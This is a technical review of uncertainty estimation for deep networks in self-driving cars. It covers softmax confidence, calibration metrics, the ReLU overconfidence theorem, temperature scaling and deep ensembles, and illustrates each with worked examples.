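# Uncertainty estimation in deep networks for autonomous driving: ensembles, single-pass methods and the detection of distribution shift

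## What uncertainty means for a self-driving car, and how it is measured

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means giving each of a model's outputs a number that indicates how far to trust it. For a self-driving car, an output might be that a patch of the image shows a pedestrian or that a van will turn left. Most of these outputs come from neural networks trained on large collections of recorded driving, but no collection completely covers the streets, weather and road users a car will encounter. A good uncertainty estimate would let the car slow down, rely on another sensor or stop when an output deserves little trust. If the estimate is poor, the car gets no warning before a mistake, or so many false alarms that it can hardly drive.

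### From the sensors to the steering

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, done in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed, while localisation software places the car on a map. Motion prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and controllers steer and brake to follow them. Some newer designs, called end-to-end, use one network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path.

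Learned models output probabilities at several points in this chain. An object detector gives each box it draws a probability for every class, and a segmentation network does the same for every pixel. A motion predictor typically proposes several future paths for a vehicle, each with a probability, such as 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 for turning. For a continuous quantity, such as the distance to a truck, a network can output a variance with its estimate. Errors at one stage affect the stages after it. If perception labels a pedestrian as a signpost, the motion predictor will forecast no movement, and the planner will choose a path suited to passing a signpost.

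### Softmax, and two sources of uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. The largest probability, 0.94, is the softmax confidence. Using it as an uncertainty score takes no extra computation, because the network computes it anyway. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so even for a photograph of a deer, the network divides all of the probability among car, cyclist and pedestrian.

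A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. For example, if a distant, blurred shape could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, more training images will not supply the detail missing from that image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as the appearance of an animal that was never in the training data, and more data would reduce it. *UECP* (2026), a paper on perception shared between vehicles, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise, measurement error and a variable environment, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data or gaps in its coverage. For planning, *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of an intersection with a blocked view, where the presence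 and speed of hidden vehicles stay uncertain however much experience the driving software has.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a practical test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If an input is added to the training set and the model is retrained, epistemic uncertainty about that input should fall but aleatoric uncertainty should not. They trained networks on growing shares of a set of handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. As the data grew, the entropy of the softmax output (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) stayed roughly the same, while a measure of how familiar the inputs were to the network rose. They also point out that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for the kinds of input the training data covers. For example, it has no meaning for a deer shown to a network trained only on cars and cyclists.

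The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the model and its inputs. The blurred shape, for example, is irreducibly ambiguous to one camera but may be clear to a car that also has lidar. Ensembles of networks allow an entropy formula that splits the total uncertainty into the two parts, but the parts do not always behave as theory predicts. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested such measures on image classifiers. The aleatoric measure was generally better at finding errors on ordinary test data, as expected, but the epistemic measure was not better under distribution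 shift, where theory favours it.

### How the road departs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts unusual inputs from a car's cameras into levels by how hard they are to detect, from faults in single pixels to whole traffic scenarios. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) provides concrete examples for such levels.

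A dead pixel, dirt on the lens or overexposure degrades an image. A change in weather, place or time of day alters the whole image, as when a car moves from European to American roads or from day to night. In all these cases a pedestrian is still a pedestrian, so the correct answer is among the trained classes. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

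A new object class is a different problem, because every label the classifier can give it is wrong. Researchers call this a semantic shift. For example, a network without a class for animals has no correct label for a deer on the road.

New behaviour by other road users may not be visible in a single frame. A person who breaks a traffic rule looks like any other person until the frames are viewed in sequence. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes situations in which the decisive information is missing from the current image. Its example is the advice to drive slowly past parked cars because a child may step out. The image may be ordinary, so a detector that looks for unusual images would not flag it.

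An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. This domain does not exactly match what the vehicle's network has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, but a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it and may still be unfamiliar to the network. A car can therefore stay within its domain and still meet inputs that its model has not learned.

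### Three tasks for one score

Researchers evaluate uncertainty scores on three different criteria. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the model gets them right. Error detection means telling the model's wrong predictions from its right ones. Calibration means that stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

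Jaeger and colleagues observe that most researchers working on OOD detection say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but measure only whether a score separates one data set from another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance from the training data in the network's internal representation proves that an input is out of distribution.

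Six invented predictions show how much the tasks can differ. The network has the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian, and its training data contained no snow or animals.

| Input | Kind covered in training? | Network's answer | Right? | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in daylight | yes | car | yes | 0.98 |
| Car in a snowstorm | no | car | yes | 0.94 |
| Pedestrian in a snowstorm | no | pedestrian | yes | 0.90 |
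| Cyclist in daylight | yes | cyclist | yes | 0.78 |
| Deer | no | cyclist | no | 0.70 |
| Distant, blurred pedestrian | yes | cyclist | no | 0.50 |

Softmax confidence works perfectly for error detection here, since both wrong answers have lower confidence than every right one. It is useless for OOD detection, as two of the three unfamiliar inputs have high confidence and the lowest confidence belongs to a familiar one. It is also poorly calibrated, because the average confidence is 0.80 but only four of the six answers are right.

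Now suppose the network reported a confidence of two thirds for all six inputs. Its calibration on this set would be perfect, but the confidences would not rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements. A good ranking is enough if the car only has to reject predictions below a confidence cut-off, which can be set on test data. A planner that weighs the probability of a collision against the disadvantages of braking needs the probability itself to be accurate.

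### The metrics

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. What counts as positive depends on the task. For error detection in the table, the positives are the two wrong answers and the negatives are the four right ones. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in all eight pairs, so the AUROC is 1. For OOD detection, there are three unfamiliar and three familiar inputs, which make nine pairs. The unfamiliar input has the lower confidence in four of them: each snow scene falls below only the car in daylight, and the deer falls below both daylight scenes. The AUROC is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Both results come from the same confidence scores, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

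FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at the single threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. With only three unfamiliar inputs, the threshold must catch all three, so it has to flag every input scoring 0.94 or below, including two of the three familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend that safety requirements specify a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate instead of a "robust" detector. Even small false-alarm rates matter, because at 20 frames per second a rate of 1% per frame averages one false alarm every five seconds.

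Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result is sensitive to bin size, and the table illustrates this. A single bin gives an error of 0.13, while splitting the predictions at 0.75 gives 0.27. The right answers are underconfident and the wrong ones overconfident, so their errors partly cancel when they share a bin.

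The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system rejects its most uncertain predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions it keeps, and risk is the error rate among those. Keeping all six predictions gives a risk of 2/6, or 33%. Rejecting the blurred pedestrian leaves one error in five, or 20%. Rejecting the deer as well leaves four predictions and no errors. This is perhaps the most natural of the four metrics for a car, because it shows how many predictions the system has to reject to reach a given error rate.

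Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the prediction at 0.98 had been wrong, the risk at a coverage of one in six would be 100%, although only one of the six predictions would have been an undetected error. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including rejected ones. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, this changed the ranking on five of six data sets.

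Risk-coverage curves and AUROC for error detection can also mislead when comparing methods, unless they are read alongside accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that a risk-coverage curve depends on the accuracy of the underlying model. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can lie lower even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. AUROC has the opposite weakness, as Jaeger and colleagues explain: a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

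The split between tasks in the invented table also appears in real data. Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with a score based on distance from the training data inside the network, using a vision transformer (a common type of image network) and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. On unseen varieties of trained categories, softmax confidence did clearly better, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.070 against 0.158 for the distance score (lower is better). On images of new classes from a different collection, the distance score did better, with 0.219 against 0.238 for softmax. A car will meet both situations, and a method chosen on new classes alone may do worse on ordinary changes of scene.

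### What the vehicle can afford

An uncertainty score also has to be computed in time. At 20 frames a second, a camera delivers a new frame every 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. The computer is in the car, so its memory and electrical power are fixed too. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark for in-vehicle computing, distinguishes this work from data-centre computing by its demands for real-time processing and accuracy.

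If a detector needs 30 milliseconds per frame, five such networks need 150 milliseconds when run one after another, or about five times the memory and computing power when run side by side. Mukhoti and colleagues identify this burden as the obstacle to using ensembles in practice. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) likewise describes the computation needed to run one network many times with random variation as unattractive for the latency budgets of self-driving.

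Using lower numerical precision saves memory but can make softmax confidence worse at detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues computed softmax confidence at different precisions for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The AUROC for error detection was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16. At low precision the highest probabilities round to exactly 1, so those predictions can't be ranked by confidence.

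## Why one trained network can be confident about inputs it has never seen

When a network with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian is shown a deer, softmax makes it divide all the probability among those three, with none left for "none of these". The network could still give each class a third, so softmax alone does not explain high confidence. The network tends to give nearly all the probability to one class partly because of the mathematics of common architectures and partly because of what training leaves undetermined.

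### The ReLU theorem

A typical convolutional image network alternates between two operations. The first is an affine function (in one dimension, a straight line), which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds constants. The second is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a classifier approaches 1 along almost every direction leading away from the data.

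The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a single affine function. Each combination of these unit states holds within a flat-sided region of input space, and there are finitely many such regions, so the network is piecewise affine.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that has left one of them cannot enter it again. The ray can thus change regions only finitely often, and beyond some distance it stays in one region for good. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. If $k$ is the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$, its softmax probability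 is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x \rangle - (a_k - a_l)}}$$

Every $\langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability tends to 1.

An example with two classes and a single input $x$ shows how quickly confidence can grow outside the training data. Suppose the logits are $x$ and $-x$, so their difference is $2x$. The confidence in the first class is then $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and above 0.9999 at $x = 5$. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, no data would support the second figure, which comes only from extending the linear logits beyond that range.

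The theorem allows fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and the "leaky" variant of ReLU, provided that the last layer is linear. No two classes may have the same vector $v$ in a region, since their logits would then differ by a constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. "Almost every" direction excludes those in which two classes tie exactly. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the internal values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Most transformers use it, so the theorem does not cover them. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, bounds the logits only for the training set.

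The softmax function alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which uses the same softmax but has logits that depend on the distance to stored training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all classes as inputs move far from the data.

### Unfamiliar inputs that are not far away

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixels in a camera image have a darkest and a brightest possible value, usually scaled to 0 and 1, so the ray soon leaves the set of possible images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but they found that the construction can still produce overconfidence there. They scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. On each of four image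 collections, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98% of the resulting images.

Noise is a poor model of an unusual road scene, though. An image of a deer on a road is mostly ordinary road, sky and trees, and it may be closer in pixel distance to a training image than two training images are to each other. The theorem therefore explains little about a network's confidence on such an image.

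A second explanation fits it better, which is that training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels on the training inputs. Elsewhere, the output depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this with five networks on one-dimensional data. All five had high softmax entropy near −4 and 4, where the classes overlapped. Between −2 and 2, where the inputs were unfamiliar, the entropy could be high or low depending on the network. This range is in a gap in the middle of the data, so none of its inputs are far away in the theorem's sense.

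They also proved a proposition about what this implies for a single network. It concerns an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same task. Average the members' softmax outputs, and call the entropy of the average the total entropy. It has two parts:

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy of the members} + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree more on input A than on input B, while the total entropy is about the same for both. The members' average softmax entropy must then be lower on A, so at least one member has lower softmax entropy on A than on B, even though the greater disagreement marks A as less familiar.

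In an invented example, an ensemble of two networks classifies objects as pedestrians or cyclists. For a blurred figure, both networks assign 0.5 to each class. For a deer, one assigns 0.95 to pedestrian and the other assigns 0.95 to cyclist. The average is an even split in both cases, with a total entropy of 1 bit. For the blurred figure, each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. For the deer, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits are disagreement. A car with only one of these networks would get a more confident answer about the deer than about the blurred figure.

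The proposition guarantees only that at least one member ranks the two inputs wrongly. It doesn't establish how many members do so, or how often real data meet the condition of similar total entropy. In one test, Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy detected unfamiliar images at about chance level, with an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.51 for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a standard network labelled with high confidence. The result therefore shows that confident failures exist, but is a poor guide to how common they are.

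### Overconfidence on familiar data, and temperature scaling

Networks can also be overconfident on data like their training data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew attention to this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared a small 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.165.

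Guo and colleagues' explanation begins with the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. When a network already labels almost every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising those probabilities, for example from 0.99 to 0.999. Larger networks have more capacity to do so. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with poorer calibration, although the researchers say they cannot claim that these factors caused it.

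As a remedy, they recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. The logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.94. With $T = 2$ they become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose $T$ after training by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013.

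Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the output, unless the output is already an even split. They also show that there is exactly one best temperature if the network makes at least one error on the held-back calibration data. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. This is a real danger when the calibration set is small. At the best temperature, they show, the average cross-entropy implied by the network's own probabilities equals the one observed on the calibration data.

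Temperature scaling matches confidence to accuracy on the calibration data and on other data like it. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, calibration and test data share one distribution. Suppose a temperature brings confidence to 0.90 on dry roads, where accuracy is also 0.90. In heavy snow, accuracy might drop to 0.60 while the same temperature yields a confidence of 0.85. This gap could not have been detected from the dry-road data. Temperature scaling also doesn't prevent overconfidence on the theorem's far-away inputs, because a logit difference of $2x/T$ still grows without limit.

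Recent measurements on large pretrained networks are consistent with this reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines networks for satellite images, with a temperature fitted on clear images. Under heavy artificial cloud, scaling left the calibration error of networks pretrained on satellite images almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling and related corrections clearly improved the calibration of current image models on familiar data and under mild corruption, but could make it worse than no correction under severe shift. This can happen when a network is underconfident on familiar data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and raises confidence everywhere, including on shifted inputs where it may already be too high.

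### Changing the training or the last layer

If rescaling the outputs is not enough, the alternative is to change the network or its training. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant on which the network was most confident, and penalised its confidence there. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

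The results depended on what the unfamiliar images looked like. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the stronger version cut the average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs of other classes, confidence stayed at 0.76 and AUROC barely changed (0.856 before, 0.852 after). An unknown object on a road is probably more like the CIFAR-100 images than the house numbers. The far-away effect also remained, as the theorem predicts for any network of this type. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled-up noise, but the noise had to be scaled by a median factor of 45 instead of 8.

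Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs and design it to have the highest probability far from the training data. Its logit is a constant plus a positively weighted sum of the squared features (the internal values that feed the last layer). As an input moves away from the data, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while the added one grows with their squares. In the two-class example, take $x$ itself as the feature and $0.1x^2 - 5$ as the added logit. At $x = 5$ the first class still has a probability above 0.999. Beyond about $x = 13.7$ the added class has the highest logit, by a growing margin. The proof covers only distant inputs. For nearby ones, Rashid and colleagues train the added class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, so its usefulness in a car would depend on how well that collection represents what the car encounters.

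A Bayesian last layer replaces the final weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. In the earlier two-class example, the logit difference was $2x$. If the weight of 2 is instead uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 2, nearly every sampled weight still gives a confident answer far from the data, but the sign of the weight decides which class it favours. About 84% of the distribution is positive, so the averaged confidence levels off at 0.84 instead of rising to 1. This prevents near-certainty but does not produce the even split one would want, and Rashid and colleagues note that Bayesian networks in general are not guaranteed to give the best confidence on distant inputs. A Gaussian process final layer also treats the output function as uncertain, and in *Beyond Accuracy* it roughly halved the overconfidence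 under a shift to heavy cloud, at comparable accuracy.

Any method that changes only the last layer still depends on the features that layer receives. If a deer produces the same features as a cyclist (an extreme form of feature collapse), the last layer cannot distinguish them.

### The case for softmax confidence

Softmax confidence detects OOD inputs better than chance on common image benchmarks, so a network's output on unfamiliar inputs is not completely arbitrary. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, observe that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on these benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to two side effects of ordinary training.

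One thing that helps a network give unfamiliar inputs low confidence is the arrangement of its last layer. Each class has a weight vector there, and training tends to make these vectors similar in length and spread their directions evenly. This leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three handwritten digits, with the last-layer weights either frozen in various positions or trained freely, and then showed them images of clothing. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at detecting that the clothing was unfamiliar.

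The other side effect is that a deep network filters for the patterns that distinguish the trained classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, or odd combinations of them, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any one class. A shorter feature vector lowers confidence in the same way as a higher temperature. Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white images to a network trained on small images of digits. The images it classified most confidently all had features that resembled digits. On this view, the low-dimensional examples that gave the softmax function its bad reputation are misleading, because a network has nothing to filter in them and their unfamiliar inputs are mainly magnified versions of familiar ones.

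Over five standard image collections, softmax entropy detected unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 short of a perfect score. By one estimate, 0.042 of that shortfall came from confident extrapolation and from confusing unfamiliar inputs with merely ambiguous ones, and 0.074 came from overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the features. The estimate assumes that the model of the feature density was accurate, but it suggests that better features would help more than a better output layer. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to new tasks reached an average AUROC of 0.995.

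That last figure comes from easy comparisons, such as distinguishing satellite images from photographs of pets. Pearce and colleagues state that their unfamiliar inputs came from unrelated collections, that the familiar data contained little ambiguity, and that softmax confidence may work less well in other settings. Road scenes differ in both respects because a new object appears in a familiar setting and many ordinary objects are distant or half hidden.

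Their results do not cover calibration, which the newer studies of large pretrained models measure. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, current models had lower calibration error after correction than older ones, even under severe shift. This is encouraging for pretraining, but it does not show whether the models' confidence separates a new object from a familiar one. Researchers still disagree about that. In *GPify*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krueger (2026) still call the softmax probability invalid for out-of-distribution data, yet their method combines it with a normalizing flow, a learned model of how probable an input is.

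## Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and cheaper variants

A network's prediction about a deer depends partly on its random starting weights, so a second network trained from different starting weights may predict something else. An ensemble runs several such networks on the same input, and disagreement between them suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

### The deep ensemble algorithm

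Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a network architecture and a training loss that is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy meets this condition.
2. Make $M$ copies of the network with different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
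3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. In use, run all $M$ networks on the input, average their output probabilities and measure how far the individual outputs differ from the average.

The original method also included training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, but the researchers found that this helped only on some data sets and made it optional.

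Older ensemble methods often train each member on a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Drawing $N$ examples with replacement from a set of $N$ yields only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from having them all. Random starting weights and shuffling the data made the networks different enough from one another. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks reduced the classification error from 22.2% to 19.1%, and adding five more reduced it only to 18.7%.

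For a continuous quantity, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a truck as 40 and 50 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The ensemble's estimate is 45 metres, with a variance of 1 + 25 = 26. Its standard deviation is therefore 5.1 metres, compared with 1 metre for either network alone.

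### Splitting the entropy

For classification, the corresponding split uses entropy. If $p_m$ is the output of member $m$, $\bar p$ the average output and $H$ the entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}}$$

The mutual information $I$ is the disagreement term from Mukhoti and colleagues' proposition. It measures how much knowing which member made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the predicted class. Researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty and the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

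The table applies the formula to the earlier examples of a blurred figure and a deer, but with stronger disagreement about the deer. Each bracket gives the probabilities of pedestrian and cyclist, and entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred figure | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
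| Deer | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averages are identical, so a planner that receives only the average cannot tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because driving closer may make the blurred figure clear enough to identify but will not help with the deer, which neither network has learned to recognise.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

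Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss. The loss of a deep network has many separate low regions, called basins or modes, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks with different random starts made clearly different predictions, while networks taken from a single training run predicted much the same things, even when their weights were far apart. Networks in different basins can therefore all fit the training data and still give different outputs for a deer.

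The members have to separate early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that copies of a network trained with different data orders stay in the same basin if they split after a certain point early in training. This is a problem for the common practice of adapting one large pretrained network to a new task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that members adapted this way tend to settle in one basin and are too similar for the ensemble to improve much. Repeating the pretraining for each member avoids this but takes much more compute. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) did so for a three-member ensemble of vision transformers in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library and benchmark.

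### When the members agree and are wrong

Ensemble members share their training data, labels and architecture, so they can make the same mistakes. If every upright figure beside the road in the training data is a pedestrian, all five members may give a shop mannequin a 0.99 probability of being a pedestrian, and the mutual information would be close to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed a simple case of this when they showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

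How much the members disagree also depends on training settings unrelated to the driving scene. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses two extreme cases. In the first, the training objective leaves part of the model undetermined. In a linear model, for example, each member keeps its random starting weights along directions in which the training inputs do not vary, so the disagreement there reflects the scale $\alpha$ of those weights. An exact Bayesian calculation would instead use the scale $\tau$ of the weights considered plausible before training, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. If $\alpha$ were a tenth of $\tau$, the variance would be 100 times too small. In the second case, the objective determines the model completely, and long enough training brings all members to the same function. Disagreement then vanishes even where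 the data leave real uncertainty. Practical ensembles fall between these extremes, so the size of their disagreement has no fixed meaning and needs checking against data.

For *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. Mutual information detected these images less well than a single network's softmax entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.835 compared with 0.860. Mean member entropy (0.881) and total entropy (0.882) did better than both.

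Their explanation follows from the entropy formula. Mutual information is high only when members disagree confidently, as in the deer example. On most of the unfamiliar images, each member was uncertain, so confident disagreement was rare. The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score and the images had been chosen for confident errors. Mutual information may therefore be most useful for detecting failures that softmax confidence misses, although one deliberately selected collection is weak evidence.

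Xia and Bouganis offer another reason why ensembles still outperform single networks at this task. Each member's entropy is a detector with its own errors, and averaging over the members cancels some of those errors. If so, averaging should also improve a better detection score. When they averaged energy, a score computed from the size of the logits, over the five members, its AUROC rose from 0.886 to 0.902.

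### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

A further problem, which Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is that the disagreement between members can shrink as the members get larger. He begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each of the two networks in the deer example is replaced with a group of 100, about half of which favour each class, both groups average close to (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information between the groups is almost zero. The networks still disagree, but within the groups. Kirsch shows that the total disagreement among the networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them, and that the disagreement between groups tends to zero as the groups grow.

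He demonstrated the effect by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell on photographs of house numbers and gradually became less useful for detecting that these images were unfamiliar.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves internally like an ensemble of ensembles, an effect he calls implicit ensembling. Each unit in a wide layer sums signals from many units in the previous layer, which may average out their differences. Theory offers some support, because under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. Kirsch describes the link to that theory as speculative.

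In experiments with small networks trained on handwritten digits, Kirsch made the hidden layers up to 128 times wider and built an ensemble of ten for each width. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the mutual information fell on both the digits and unfamiliar images of clothing. The average gap in mutual information between clothing and digits narrowed from 0.188 to 0.100. The AUROC for telling them apart still rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848, which was possible because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, not on the size of the gap. A car maker that enlarged its networks but kept the old alarm threshold could therefore miss more unfamiliar inputs even though the ranking had improved. The ranking can also get worse, as in experiments Kirsch cites by Fellaji and Pennerath, where detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

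If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract the members. Kirsch learned ten masks for one wide digit classifier, each keeping some rows and columns of the weight matrices and removing the rest. The procedure favoured masks that differed from each other and whose sub-networks still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the original width, but their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

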